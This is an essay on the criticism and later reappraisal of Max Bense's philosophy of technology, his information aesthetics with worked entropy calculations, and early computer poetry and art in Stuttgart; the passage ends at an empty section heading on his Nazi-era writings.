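# Criticism and reappraisal of Max Bense's philosophy of technology and machine aesthetics

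## What Bense proposed, 1949 to 1969

Max Bense (1910–1990) was a German philosopher trained in physics and mathematics who treated technology, art and literature as one field of study. He held that modern people live a "technical existence" among machines, functions and calculations, whereas earlier generations had lived among natural things. In the 1950s he began to describe works of art with the mathematics of communication engineering, and in the 1960s he championed computer-generated poems and drawings. Critics called his trust in technology technocratic, his numerical measure of art formalist, and his comparison of machine functions with mental ones reductive.

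Bense took his doctorate at Bonn in December 1937, according to *Max Bense's Informational and Semiotical Aesthetics* by Elisabeth Walther, his assistant and closest collaborator. After the war he became curator and professor at the University of Jena, in the Soviet zone, and in 1948 he fled west. He came to Stuttgart as a visiting professor in 1949 and became professor of philosophy and theory of science there in 1950, according to *On the relationships between philosophy of technology, cybernetics, and aesthetics* (Leopold, 2022). From 1954 to 1958 he also taught at the new Ulm School of Design, where he set up a department to train writers for the press, radio, television and film. The writers, artists, mathematicians and students who gathered around Bense and Walther in these years are known as the Stuttgart School.

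### Technical existence and metatechnics

Bense's essay *Technical Existence* (1949, published in English in 2020) begins with an inventory of the modern world: gears, timetables, mine shafts, unions, laboratories, institute directors. He wrote that people now live in "a network of visible and invisible functions and relations" rather than in landscapes and gardens, and that they have given parts of this network names such as city and country. He was not celebrating this. In his account, people are "the captive guests of everything we have created", who both love and hate the forms of technology and cannot escape them by withdrawing.

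Bense concluded from this description that philosophy had to supply a theory. If technology is the reality in which people find themselves, he argued, regretting the loss of nature does not help them master it. Rul Gunzenhäuser, a mathematician from Bense's circle who later helped establish computer science in Stuttgart, follows this part of the essay closely in *Max Bense* (1990). Theory was to be the foundation that ceremony and convention had once been, and if it decayed, the technical world would decay too. Bense thought people had built this world without being able to master it intellectually, and so also lacked an ethics for it. He wanted education to train specialists for their roles and preserve their ability to produce ideas. His theory included limits on engineering from 1949 on, since he held that a technical ethics would have to reckon with possible technical self-destruction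 and restrict which inventions people carry out.

William Stewart, who translated Bense's essay, takes its main argument to be that technology is a "historical a priori" for human beings. In *The Higher Forms Are Also the Weaker Ones*, he explains this to mean that technology conditions what a human being is as an intellectual being. On this reading, people do not first exist in a purely natural state and then pick up tools.

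According to Stewart, Bense wrote the essay before he encountered cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had named in 1948. The gap cannot have been long, since Oswald's *Max Bense and the Information Aesthetics* dates Bense's reading of Wiener's book to 1949, the year of the essay. Two years later Bense published "Kybernetik oder die Metatechnik einer Maschine" (cybernetics, or the metatechnics of a machine), an essay on the book. Leopold quotes the essay's central passages.

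The argument there starts from logic. A proposition is either true or false, and engineers can convert such logical principles into technical ones, so that a machine carries out steps of mathematical thinking. Bense traced that ambition back at least to Blaise Pascal in the seventeenth century. He thought Wiener's machines went further because they had functions that correspond to certain abilities of human consciousness, such as memory. In his view, technology had entered an area once closed to it, and the line between material and non-material things had begun to blur. He named the result metatechnics, on the model of metaphysics and metamathematics, and described it as an expansion of technology "under the skin of the world". He asserted a correspondence between functions but did not say, in the passages that Leopold quotes, that a machine with a memory is conscious.

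He expected the idea to trouble people. In a preface to the German edition of Louis Couffignal's book on "thinking machines" (1955), which Gunzenhäuser quotes, Bense wrote that the decisive technical event of the age was the construction of the great mathematical machines, not the atomic bomb. He argued that these machines reached further into social and mental life than older ones, which had supplied energy and done work, because they handled communication and information. He added that people regard mental work as a human privilege and the basis of their dignity, and see both diminished by machines that are called "thinking machines" with some justification.

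### A number for a work of art

In the afterword to a 1949 book on mathematics in art, Bense outlined an aesthetics that would trace mind back to form and form back to mathematics. Walther, in *Die Entwicklung der Ästhetik im Werk von Max Bense*, quotes him as explaining that he knew no other way to speak about form that others could check. He found the tools for this theory in the mid-1950s, when he read *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* by Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver, which gave a way to calculate the information in a message. The attempt to describe and measure art by this means became known as information aesthetics. Its other founder was Abraham Moles, a physicist and psychologist in Strasbourg.

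In *Information Aesthetics* (2012), Frieder Nake, a mathematician and early computer artist from the Stuttgart circle, describes Bense's method, which he also came to object to. Its basic assumption is that a work has an "aesthetic state" that does not depend on who is looking. Nake compares the hoped-for measure of this state to a thermometer. Someone who comes in from the snow finds a room hot and someone who has been sitting in it finds it chilly, but the thermometer shows 21 degrees to both.

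To apply the method, one first treats the work as a selection from a repertoire, a stock of elementary signs. In a text these may be letters or words. A painting has no such ready-made units, so the analyst lays a grid over it and takes the different kinds of cell as the signs. One then counts how often each sign occurs, which gives every sign a probability p. Shannon's formula turns these probabilities into the entropy H, the average information per sign in bits:

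H = −Σ p lg p

Here lg is the logarithm to base 2, and the sum runs over all the signs in the repertoire. A rare sign is harder to predict and carries more information than a common one. For a repertoire of r signs, H reaches its maximum, Hmax = lg r, when all the signs are equally frequent.

The idea of scoring a work came from another source. The American mathematician George David Birkhoff had proposed in 1928 that the aesthetic measure of an object is its order divided by its complexity, M = O/C, and he tried this out on polygons and vases. Gunzenhäuser, in his doctoral thesis, rewrote the fraction in Shannon's terms. For complexity he put the entropy H. For order he put the redundancy R, the share by which the entropy falls short of its maximum:

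R = (Hmax − H)/Hmax

m = R/H = 1/H − 1/lg r

The last step follows because R is the same as 1 − H/Hmax, and dividing that by H leaves 1/H − 1/Hmax.

As an example of the calculation, suppose a painter has coloured a strip of eight cells, using red four times, blue twice, and yellow and black once each.

| Colour | Cells | p | Information in one cell (−lg p) | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
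| Red | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Blue | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.5 |
| Yellow | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.375 |
| Black | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.375 |

The contributions add up to H = 1.75 bits per cell. Four equally frequent colours would give Hmax = lg 4 = 2 bits, so R = 0.25/2 = 0.125 and m = 0.125/1.75, or about 0.071. If the painter had used each colour twice, R and m would both be zero. With five red cells and one cell of each other colour, H drops to about 1.55 and m rises to about 0.146. The calculation uses only the number of cells of each colour, so the painter could rearrange the cells without changing m.

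Students at Ulm did such sums by hand. Oswald reproduces an exercise from Bense's 1956 class in which Gui Bonsiepe, later a well-known design theorist, analysed the distribution of colours in a picture he had painted and calculated its information content as 191.02 bits, compared with 14 for the eight-cell strip. Such figures were not meant as praise. Walther notes that Birkhoff's measure can only compare objects of one family, and that Bense kept aesthetics separate from the study of how works affect their viewers. In *Small Abstract Aesthetics*, Bense described his theory as research rather than interpretation, and as open to revision. He replaced beauty with the "aesthetic condition" of an object as the theory's central concept.

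### Artificial poetry

Theo Lutz, a mathematics student at the Technische Hochschule in Stuttgart (now the University of Stuttgart), was writing his diploma thesis when he thought that the statistics used to analyse texts might also be used to generate them, as Bernhart (2020) relates in *„As a Hobby at First*. Lutz at first wanted artificial texts to compare with natural ones. Bense and Gunzenhäuser were enthusiastic, and Bense suggested using words from Franz Kafka, according to Robillard (2021) in *Max Bense en visionnaire*. Bense himself never used a computer and threw dice for his own experiments with chains of letters.

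Lutz wrote the program in 1959 for the university's Zuse Z22. In *Stochastic texts*, Lutz (1959) explains that he stored sixteen nouns and sixteen adjectives from Kafka's novel *The Castle*. The program uses a random number to pick a noun from memory and another to pick "a", "every", "no" or "not every". The memory cell after the noun holds a code for its gender, so that the teleprinter can print the matching German form. The program then adds "is", a random adjective and a link to a second sentence built in the same way. The link is a full stop five times out of eight; "and", "or" and "therefore" each appear one time in eight. One result reads, in translation, "Not every look is near. No village is late."

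With four openings, sixteen nouns and sixteen adjectives, the program can form 1,024 sentences. Any sentence can come first or second in a pair, joined by any of four links, so there are 4 × 1,024², or 4,194,304, possible pairs. The Z22 produced about fifty pairs, and Bense's magazine *augenblick* printed thirty-five. In *Kafka stochastisch*, Schlesinger (2020) finds the novelty in this disproportion, which shifts attention from the single text to the whole class of texts that an algorithm defines. Lutz was not the first to generate text with a computer, since Christopher Strachey had already generated love letters on one in Manchester.

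Lutz also sketched an extension in which a table would hold the probability of each adjective following each noun, and the machine would print only combinations whose probability was above a certain value. A second program could raise the probabilities in sentences that had turned out "meaningful" and lower those in the others. Lutz wrote that the machine would then, in a certain way, have learned.

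Bense gave such texts a theory in a 1962 essay on natural and artificial poetry, which Gendolla quotes at length in *No Preexistent World*. Natural poetry, by Bense's definition, presupposes a person with a poetic consciousness. That person's experiences, feelings, memories and thoughts form a world that exists before the poem, and the person can express this world in language. The poem begins with an intention. Artificial poetry, such as a machine may produce, has no such consciousness or world behind it and can have only a "material origin". Writing it no longer continues somebody's existence, and a reader cannot sensibly extract a lyrical "I" or a fictional world from the words.

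The line "Every stranger is far" appears in Lutz's printout because random numbers picked its words from a list. If a person had written it in a poem, a reader could ask who feels this distance, and from whom. Bense did not deny that readers may glimpse a world in such lines, but he called any such world involuntary. He likened artificial poetry to numbers, in that it realizes words and their connections as linguistic material without using them as carriers of meaning. His definition depends on where a text comes from, so one of two identical lines could count as artificial poetry and the other not.

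### Generative aesthetics

In 1965, Georg Nees, a mathematician at Siemens in Erlangen, showed a small set of computer drawings in the gallery of the Technische Hochschule from 5 to 19 February. In *Max Bense, Elisabeth Walther (eds.): rot 19*, dusan (2012) repeats a description of the show as the first exhibition of algorithmic art anywhere. A fourteen-page booklet accompanied it in *rot*, the series Bense and Walther edited, and contained six of the drawings and Nees's plain-language account of his programs. The title page credited the computer alongside Nees and Bense, which the Heike Werner Galerie describes as a provocation. The writer Reinhard Döhl remembered the exhibition as "turbulent".

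In *projekte generativer ästhetik*, his three-page contribution to the booklet, Bense defined generative aesthetics as the sum of the operations, rules and theorems that deliberately and methodically produce aesthetic states when applied to a set of material elements. He compared it to the linguist Noam Chomsky's generative grammar, which seeks to state rules that generate the sentences of a language. Just as a grammar yields sentences that realize a grammatical schema, generative aesthetics yields works that realize an aesthetic structure. One must first analyze existing works to extract a structure and describe it abstractly, then impose it on a new set of unordered elements. Bense insisted that this is a principle of generation, different from applying a stencil.

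Bense listed four ways to describe such a structure. A semiotic description sorts the signs in a work into classes, following the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A metric description records distances and proportions, and captures the visible composition. A statistical description records how often elements occur, and a topological one records properties of whole sets of elements, such as whether they are connected or open. The entropy formula served only the statistical description, the one that made information aesthetics famous.

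Bense wrote that the central motive of generative aesthetics is the artificial production of probabilities that deviate from a norm. A work has aesthetic information only so far as it contains something new. In a longer English version from 1971, he illustrated this with a text that only repeats the word "is" and so offers nothing new. Putting a different noun before each "is" ("snow is thunderstorm is rain is summer") creates an order with some innovation. The same version describes one of Nees's programs, which draws sixty lines inside a rectangle, parallel to its narrow sides, at random positions that crowd towards those sides. The programmer sets the rule, and a random number generator determines the positions. Bense argued that a machine can combine planning with chance in this way to methodically produce the unpredictability that people demand of art.

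Bense addressed the question of whose work the drawing is in a speech on 5 November 1965, when he opened a joint show of Nees and Nake in a Stuttgart bookshop. The speech appeared again after his death in *Computergrafik* (Bense 1990). He said that the essential part of "artificial art" is the program for the aesthetic state, which the machine then realizes in some material. He considered the program generally a product of consciousness and therefore human, although he said machines might in a certain respect develop programs too, in a way analogous to consciousness.

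Over the following years Bense wrote less about information theory and more about signs. By 1969, in a paperback introduction to information aesthetics, he was setting out Peirce's semiotics in formal notation. Oswald points out that there was somewhat more room for meaning in semiotics than in Shannon's statistics, and that Bense made the change without rejecting the mathematics of the 1950s.

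## Charges of technocracy, formalism and reduction, 1950 to 2012

### Technocracy

Bense wanted people to master the technical world through theory, but an American reviewer noted in an essay on him in *Partisan Review* (1954) that intellectuals were the only class of people he was concerned with. In the reviewer's summary, Bense held that intellectuals had surrendered their function as planners of society to brute power. The essay quotes his hope that intelligence would enter politics "as a matter of course" and speak in parliaments and governments as medical, poetic, technical, literary and scientific intelligence.

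The objection was that scholars and artists would end up as rulers, alongside the engineers and mathematicians. The reviewer thought this indirectly reintroduced Plato's oligarchy, called the programme a "planned economy of the mind" in the *Partisan Review* essay, and asked what ends it was supposed to serve. A passage by Bense printed with the essay makes that question harder to dismiss. In *A Selection of Passages from Max Bense's Work*, Bense (1954) wrote that we can learn nothing about values from technological progress, only whether people have developed certain chains of thought rigorously. If he was right, planners have to get their goals from somewhere other than the technology.

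*Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which Max Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno wrote in Californian exile in the 1940s, also provided grounds for a critique from the left. They argued that reason bent on controlling nature turns into domination over people and falls back into the myth it was meant to replace. On this view, a philosophy that asks people to think more like engineers would make matters worse. Bense reviewed the book in the journal *Merkur* in January 1950, under the title "Hegel and the Californian emigration". Claus Zittel quotes much of the review in *Max Bense und der kalifornische Hegel*.

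Bense joked that a whim of the world spirit had carried a group of left-wing Hegelians to the place where the mind was making its latest progress, and that they had failed to notice it. He blamed Hegel's language for leaving them with a vague idea of dialectic that yielded no checkable statements, and said they had never corrected it with the modern logic that Quine, Nagel and others were developing in America. His main argument was against Horkheimer and Adorno's conclusion that increasingly formal sciences were turning into mythology, which he said rested on confusing mathematical symbols with metaphorical ones. Bense held that mathematical and mythical thinking are independent ways of expressing the world. In his view, either may recede for a time but neither dies out, so one cannot turn into the other as its antithesis.

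This is a fair challenge to the book's logic, but it does not address the politics. Even if two forms of thought are independent, one of them can still serve domination, and Bense does not discuss this in the passages Zittel quotes. Zittel also expresses a reservation, leaving open whether Bense could have foreseen that philosophy would behead itself by shrinking to pure formalism.

Encyclopedias list Adorno among Bense's critics, though it is unclear which text supports this. Where Adorno does name Bense, he agrees with him. *The Essay as Form* (Adorno, 1958) twice quotes an article on the essay that Bense published in *Merkur* in 1947. In the first quotation, Bense describes an essayist as someone who experiments, turning an object over and attacking it from different angles. In the second, he calls the essay the form of "the critical category of our mind", which Adorno uses to support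 his own view of the essay as a critique of ideology.

Bense wrote that article before he took up information theory, so Adorno's approval does not extend to the aesthetic measure. Other parts of *The Essay as Form* would count against the measure. Adorno complains about art that makes technique absolute, eliminates expression and claims to be science, and he holds that cultural artifacts resist analysis into elements. That is a direct objection to laying a grid over a painting and counting the cells, though Adorno does not connect it with Bense.

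Bense himself came into conflict with conservatives in power, as his former student Günter Ropohl recounts in "Der Fall Bense" (the Bense case), his talk in Universität Stuttgart's *Zum Gedenken an Max Bense* (2000). In 1960 the senate of the Technische Hochschule voted unanimously to propose Bense, then an associate professor, for a full chair. That December Autenrieth, a senior official in the state's education ministry, told a discussion circle of the governing Christian Democrats (CDU) that one chair at the school had a "strong slope towards the East" and that the ministry had refused a promotion because of the professor's anti-religious writings. A local CDU committee then circulated an invented quotation in which the unnamed professor declared East German sympathies. Kurt Georg Kiesinger, the state premier and later chancellor, asked whether a democracy had to put up with such people.

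Autenrieth attended a general assembly that the students called in January 1961. He equated the slope towards the East with atheism, said that the professor lacked quality, and appealed to his own conscience as a Christian. He cited a lecturer who had called the words "I am the way, the truth and the life" a formula unworthy of human beings. Ropohl, a mechanical engineering student, named Bense as the author and read out the whole passage, which connects the claim to a monopoly on truth with the claim to power. Autenrieth said he had not understood it, and the hall laughed. A tape recording caught him whispering that he had not wanted Bense's name to come up.

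The suspicion that Bense was a communist was odd, since he had left Jena in 1948 after lecturing against the theses of a Soviet philosopher. The Social Democrats proposed a second chair of philosophy for balance, and it went to Robert Spaemann, who was nicknamed the "Anti-Bense". Bense was not promoted until 18 May 1966.

Ropohl took part in the affair and admired Bense, and he told the story partly to attack the university policy of 2000. Still, the affair makes it hard to describe Bense as conforming to the society around him. He had a theory of at least one kind of power, the kind based on claiming to own the truth. This does not answer the *Partisan Review* objection, because someone can oppose church and party and still want experts to plan society.

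Christoph Hubig, who later taught philosophy of technology in Stuttgart, comes closer to meeting it in the same Universität Stuttgart volume. On his reading, Bense's test of whether a world is habitable was the individual person, who is necessarily subject to administration but must still be able to project a life of his or her own into the world. Hubig takes organization in Bense to mean a continuing process that serves individual lives, not a fixed bureaucracy. He also reads Bense's statement that only "programmable" worlds are humanly habitable as a claim about free design, and warns against reducing it to simple planning. This reading gives planners a standard but leaves open who appoints them and what the people in the plan can do if they disagree.

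Horst Thomé, then dean of the philosophy faculty, said at the same event that Bense's demand that people organize progress consciously had amounted to opposition in the 1950s, when West German culture appealed to Goethe and the Christian West against technology. By 2000 efficiency and innovation were official slogans, and Thomé thought one could now revive Bense as a "streamlined" scientist with private quirks.

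### Reduction of mind

Bense's talk of machines with functions like memory could be taken to imply that some machines have a part of consciousness, since memory is an ability of consciousness. This follows only if remembering something is no more than storing and retrieving it. A person who remembers a summer usually also experiences something, and nothing about a memory cell shows that it experiences anything.

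Bense's more careful statements stop short of that premise. In *Ästhetische Information* (1956) he wrote about machines whose random elements "approximately" reproduce one function of consciousness, arbitrary decision. A random number generator resembles a person choosing on a whim in that nobody can predict either, but this does not give the generator reasons or awareness. The book's closing lines describe a growing "approach and reconciliation" between consciousness and machine, which implies that the two are still distinct.

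Bense reasoned more loosely in a short 1970 text on the self and the car. He begins by distinguishing the car, which a person has, from the "I", which a person is. He then declares that driving abolishes this difference, because either the self or the car can be what drives. Only afterwards does he give them separate tasks, with the self supplying data and the car turning the data into movement. The text is half a joke, but Bense concludes from a shared function that the difference has disappeared, just as his critics feared.

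The philosopher Gotthard Günther, who worked on logic and cybernetics in the United States, wrote a long and enthusiastic review of the 1956 book, *Sein und Ästhetik* (1957, reissued 2004). He accepted Bense's view that modern aesthetics applies "beautiful" to signs and their arrangement, whereas classical aesthetics had applied it to things such as the moon or a rose. Günther thought this freed aesthetics from European taste, so one theory might cover Buddhist architecture, Indian music and *The Magic Flute*. He also credited Bense with visionary power for the line about consciousness and machine.

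Günther agreed with Bense most explicitly on metaphysics. Bense held that the world contains only two really distinct processes. The physical process tends towards an even distribution and ends in heat death, while the aesthetic process produces improbable order, and with it objects that have outlines and individuality. Günther accepted this and added that identity and non-identity remain in balance between the two. He wrote that older metaphysics had assumed that matter and mind are ultimately identical, whereas in Bense's book this becomes the last and hardest problem. On this reading, the charge of reduction fits Bense poorly, because he does not reduce either side to the other.

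Günther instead criticized the book for being far too short, with only five pages on what he considered its philosophical high point. He also noted that Bense used only Wiener's version of information, in which information measures order and is the negative of entropy, and passed over Shannon's, in which it is entropy itself. Günther did not think the two versions contradict each other, but the choice matters for Gunzenhäuser's later formula. In the 1956 book, more information means more order, whereas in Gunzenhäuser's fraction the information H stands for complexity and lowers the score.

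Günther also objected that the book lacked a theory of communication, which Bense had postponed to a later volume. Without one, the book could not explain how a theory of this kind passes from one consciousness to another. Critics of the aesthetic measure later made its lack of a receiver a central complaint.

### Formalism in art

Formalist theories attend to how the parts of a work fit together and neglect what the work means. Bense's aesthetic measure does not register even how the parts fit together, so calling it formalist is too generous. Frieder Nake knew this from experience, having written programs based on the theory. In *Kunstliche Kunst* (1996), he concluded that information aesthetics had "failed miserably" and was of historical interest only. He explained why more fully in 2012.

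Nake's most basic objection concerns what Shannon's formula measures, which is the average information per sign for a source that keeps producing messages. Bense's students instead counted the signs in a single work and treated the shares as probabilities. He calls this fundamentally wrong, because such counts only approximate the probabilities of a source. The painter's strip of eight cells, with four red, two blue, one yellow and one black, shows how rough the approximation can be. If the painter picked colours at random with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, only about one strip in twenty would have exactly those counts. Most of the others would give a different score for the same source.

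All 840 arrangements of these eight cells score 0.071. The statistics of single signs do not measure symmetry, form or neighbourhood, so Nake argues that it makes no sense to speak of order at this level.

One of two ways to bring arrangement back is to consider how likely each sign is to follow another. *Informatieteorie en literatuurteorie*, a Dutch review article prompted by Bense's 1969 paperback, does this after working through the same 4-2-1-1 distribution with letters. The method captures context in theory, but there is soon too little data, because the strip has only seven neighbouring pairs and four colours allow sixteen kinds of pair.

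Helmar Frank, another mathematician in the movement, proposed the other way, which was to combine signs into larger "supersigns" and recalculate the entropy at each level. Cutting the strip into four pairs gives 1.5 bits per pair for the order red-red, red-red, blue-blue, yellow-black, and 2 bits for red-blue, blue-red, red-yellow, black-red. The result now depends on the arrangement, but also on where the analyst chooses to cut. Frank proposed stopping at the level where the information first fits into a viewer's short-term memory. That made the viewer part of the calculation, which an aesthetics of the object was supposed to avoid.

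Another problem with the formula m = 1/H − 1/lg r is that the score grows without limit as one colour takes over and H approaches zero. The table uses a repertoire of four colours throughout, and its last column multiplies R by H instead of dividing R by H.

| Cells of each colour | H in bits | R/H | R × H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.75 | 0.071 | 0.219 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
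| 7, 1, 0, 0 | 0.54 | 1.34 | 0.396 |
| 997, 1, 1, 1 | 0.034 | 28.7 | 0.034 |

A thousand cells with three specks of colour have the highest score in the division column. A completely red strip has no score because its H is zero.

The psychologist Hans Jürgen Eysenck had already questioned Birkhoff's formula, order divided by complexity (O/C), in the early 1940s. According to Nake, Eysenck's work led to a large number of experiments, many of which suggested that the formula was wrong. Moles proposed O × C, which came closer to how people value things. He expected people to find a work banal when it carries very little information and chaotic when it carries close to the maximum, and to value it most somewhere in between. The last column of the table follows this pattern, but it still does not distinguish between the 840 strips.

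Moles also defended measurement, arguing that a measure locates one aspect of a thing on a scale, whereas value depends on a judgement made in a particular situation. He placed value judgements outside scientific aesthetics. If this is right, Eysenck's results do not refute the aesthetic measure, because it never predicted what people would like. But then the measure's purpose is unclear. Nake writes that both founders had expected a measure that would allow judgements of aesthetic objects as such.

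He tested the theory in practice in Toronto in 1968–69 with a program called Generative Aesthetics I, which was meant to produce a picture that satisfied every aesthetic measure he knew. For each colour he set permitted ranges for its frequency, its information and two of Frank's measures, "surprise" and "penetration". Surprise is the information in a sign divided by the average, so a yellow cell in the small strip scores 3/1.75, or 1.71, and a red one 0.57. Penetration is surprise multiplied by the sign's probability, and is highest for signs that are fairly common but still somewhat unexpected. Within these limits the program searched for the best value of Gunzenhäuser's measure.

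When a solution existed, the program produced a list of probabilities for the colours. Infinitely many pictures would satisfy such a list, so Nake had to write a second program to place the colours in a grid. It printed dozens of patterns, and he made two of them by hand. His mother threw one away, and the other is in the Museum Abteiberg in Mönchengladbach. Nake says he learned a lot of mathematics from the project and stopped believing in numerical aesthetics.

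Nake also objects that Bense's theory leaves out the observer. In his view, an artist can produce a work, but it takes a society to make it a work of art, and a model built for telephone traffic cannot account for that. Familiarity alone is a problem for the theory, since a poem is less surprising on the fifth reading even though its letter counts are the same. In 1996 Nake had asked what separates the aesthetics of an object from its physics if the perceiver is removed.

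Hubig defends Bense by pointing to semiotics. He says it is a misunderstanding that Bense reduced works to their formal structure. Bense meant the numerical analysis to isolate the material, so that an analysis of signs could then establish what the material refers to and how someone interprets it. Nake agrees that the semiotic approach is the part that lasted. His objection about sources still applies to the numerical step, even if one treats that step as preparation.

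Nake also explains why many intellectuals wanted an aesthetics without a subject. The Nazi regime had very successfully used feeling and spectacle to display its power, and after 1945 many of them could not accept anything irrational or emotional in aesthetics. This explains the appeal of a numerical measure that no one's enthusiasm could change, but it does not correct the flaws in the formula.

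Nake did find a use for the central mistake of information aesthetics, which was to treat each picture as a mere representative of a class. That is a poor way to look at a Dürer woodcut, but someone who writes a drawing program does create a class of pictures, and each printout is only an instance of it. A theory that does not distinguish one strip from the other 839 therefore fits program-generated art better than it fits painting.

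## The return to Bense in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, 2000 to today

The first people to call for a return to Bense had worked with him. In 1990, the year Bense died, Gunzenhäuser noted that almost 50,000 people in West Germany were studying computer science and asked whether it was time for their teachers to take up Bense's ideas about thinking machines and technical existence. Elisabeth Walther, who was also Bense's life partner, edited four volumes of his selected writings in 1997 and 1998 and gave his papers to the German Literature Archive in Marbach in 2000. Bonitz (2024) drew on those papers for the book *Diskursive Unruhe* and writes there that every approach to Bense's work still relies on Walther's.

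### A mathematical existentialist

The University of Stuttgart published a commemorative volume for what would have been Bense's ninetieth birthday, in February 2000. In it, Christoph Hubig called Bense's whole philosophy "mathematical existentialism". Existentialists hold that people have no fixed nature and make themselves what they are by their choices. Hubig found this idea in *Technical Existence*, with one restriction. Bense held that people have to design their lives inside a world that already exists, full of machines and functions, which they cannot put off like a draft on paper.

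Hubig argued that for Bense mathematics, too, rests on choice. Someone has to choose the definitions, and a proof holds only within the domain those definitions mark out. Bense therefore paired proof with doubt, as he thought Descartes had done. He rejected what he called the Leibnizian ideology of mathematics but kept mathematics as an instrument. Hubig compared him to Camus's Sisyphus because Bense kept demanding a complete rational grasp of the world although he knew he would not get one.

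This answers part of the charge of reduction, since someone who thinks that every proof has limits is unlikely to think that calculation fully accounts for the mind. Hubig's evidence on technocracy is mixed. He cites Bense's 1949 call for limits on engineering, but he also quotes the end of Bense's 1969 paperback, which calls the "planned anticipation" of a future artificial reality decisive. Hubig takes this as an ideal that nobody can fully reach, but a reader who already suspected Bense of wanting a planned society would see the passage as confirmation.

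Horst Thomé, the dean, was less enthusiastic. He pointed out that Edgar Allan Poe had already compared writing to technical production, that the Dadaists had treated language as material, and that the Futurists had announced a new technical age. He thought Bense's finest achievement was reconnecting German literature with the avant-garde from which the Nazis had cut it off. Thomé also remarked that Bense had become useful to his colleagues, who invoked him whenever someone threatened the standing of the humanities at a technical university. He first called Bense the faculty's patron saint and then, because Bense had been an atheist, its myth.

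In 2004 Bense's work found readers beyond the university that had employed him. Büscher, Herrmann and Hoffmann (2004) published the collection *Ästhetik als Programm* (aesthetics as a programme) in Berlin, where Hoffmann worked at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. Herrmann also wrote about Bense's modernity that year in a yearbook for media history.

### The exhibition in Karlsruhe

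ZKM marked Bense's hundredth birthday in 2010 with the exhibition "Bense und die Künste" (Bense and the arts). Margit Rosen, Jens Lutz, Miriam Stürner and Peter Weibel curated the exhibition, which showed Bense's publications beside prints, paintings and sculptures by artists who mattered to him or whom he influenced. It also included manuscripts, photographs and recordings of his radio plays and television appearances.

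The exhibition most likely opened at 11 a.m. on Sunday, 7 February, Bense's birthday. The press announcement, *Bense and the Arts*, gives that date and schedules the first guided tour for the following Sunday. *Bense and the Arts (Opening)* (2010), an entry in ZKM's online calendar, gives Thursday, 11 February, also at 11 a.m. The calendar entry is probably wrong, because the museum opened at 11 on Sundays but at 10 on Thursdays.

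ZKM compared Bense's international impact on art and literature with that of the semiotician and novelist Umberto Eco and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. It also wrote that his aesthetics of technical existence came decades before the "media-theoretical turn" of the 1980s in literature and the humanities. The publication of *Technical Existence* in 1949 supports the second claim. But Bense could have been early without influencing those who came later, and Bonitz describes him as strangely forgotten.

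The comparison with Eco and McLuhan is harder to defend. *Technical Existence* did not appear in English until 2020, when the journal *Grey Room* published the translation. In his introduction, Stewart writes that those who invoke Bense present him as "an unfairly overlooked patriarch" of media theory and the digital humanities, among other fields, whereas McLuhan was never overlooked in that way. Stewart thinks that the late semiotics' reputation for being esoteric and opaque has hidden the broader work of Bense's first forty years. He chose the 1949 essay to help correct this.

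ZKM also holds the estate of Elisabeth Walther (later Walther-Bense), who died in 2018. Leopold reproduces some of it, including Walther's photographs of Lygia Clark's 1964 exhibition in Stuttgart and pictures from the couple's travels in Brazil. Walther's papers include an unfinished biography of Bense, which according to Bonitz she wrote at first in full and later only in notes. Nearly all of Bense's letters are in Marbach, so researchers need both archives.

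### Style and the digital humanities

On 2 and 3 February 2018 the Stuttgart Research Centre for Text Studies, home of the university's Max Bense research centre, held a workshop on Bense in Marbach. The organisers wrote that research on him had remained limited and patchy, possibly because people often labelled him a pioneer of computer art. The research centre had prepared a large online edition of his writings with partners in Marbach and at ZKM. The organisers asked how his early texts from the Nazi period related to the later ones, and whether information aesthetics was a forerunner of the digital humanities, the study of culture with computers.

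Two volumes of essays followed. Uhl and Zittel published *Max Bense. Weltprogrammierung* (programming the world), which grew out of a 2010 conference, in October 2018. In one chapter, Christoph Ernst argues that Bense's essay on the essay at least inspired Adorno's much more famous one, which has overshadowed it ever since. The second volume, *Max Bense: Werk – Kontext – Wirkung* (work, context, influence), appeared in 2019 and took its title from the workshop.

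The 2019 volume contains the closest examination of Bense's formalism. Zittel (2019), in *„Geist ist wesentlich Form“. Max Benses Stilbegriffe*, follows Bense's concept of style over three decades and finds that it turned into its opposite. In 1940 Bense suggested in a Cologne newspaper that a "mathematics of style" was possible, but three years later he rejected the idea of measuring style. In his history of mathematics, published in 1946 and 1949, he claimed that baroque art and the infinitesimal calculus share one style, and that artistic style can be reduced to mathematical structure. Zittel calls this programme reductionist and considers the history behind it neither original nor consistent.

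Hubig's defence of Bense against the charge of formalism dealt with the 1969 paperback. Zittel's evidence supports the critics on the books of the 1940s.

Zittel dates the break to 1958, when Bense and Walther published a manifesto on typography by the French poet Francis Ponge. Ponge was working on a text about the apricot and wanted a typeface whose letter *a* looked as much like the fruit as possible. Bense concluded that a text is also a surface, which one can describe before interpreting the words.

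He combined this idea with the statistics of Wilhelm Fucks, who calculated a text's entropy from the number of syllables in its words. Bense also distinguished writers with a large vocabulary, such as James Joyce, from writers who repeat a small one, such as Gertrude Stein. For Joyce's *Ulysses* he cited these counts:

| Times a word occurs (f) | Number of such words (n) | n × f² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,432 | 16,432 |
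| 2 | 4,776 | 19,104 |
| 3 | 2,194 | 19,746 |
| 10 | 220 | 22,000 |

The number of words falls by a factor of about 75 from the first row to the last, while the product in the third column rises by only a third. Bense regarded this balance, or a shift in it, as a mark of style, by which he now meant only the conventional, repetitive side of a work. For him, the new part of a work was its aesthetic information, and he accepted that an analysis of style loses it.

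Zittel sees in this a systematic theory for the digital humanities that goes well beyond the field's own modest attempts. His argument is conceptual, and he does not compare Bense's measures with a current method on the same texts. The measures also still have the old weakness of ignoring arrangement, since shuffling all the words of *Ulysses* would not change the table. Bense's proposed measure for typography again counts parts, this time the arcs, angles and strokes that make up the letters, although treating the text as a surface should have helped him account for arrangement.

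### The writings of the Nazi years

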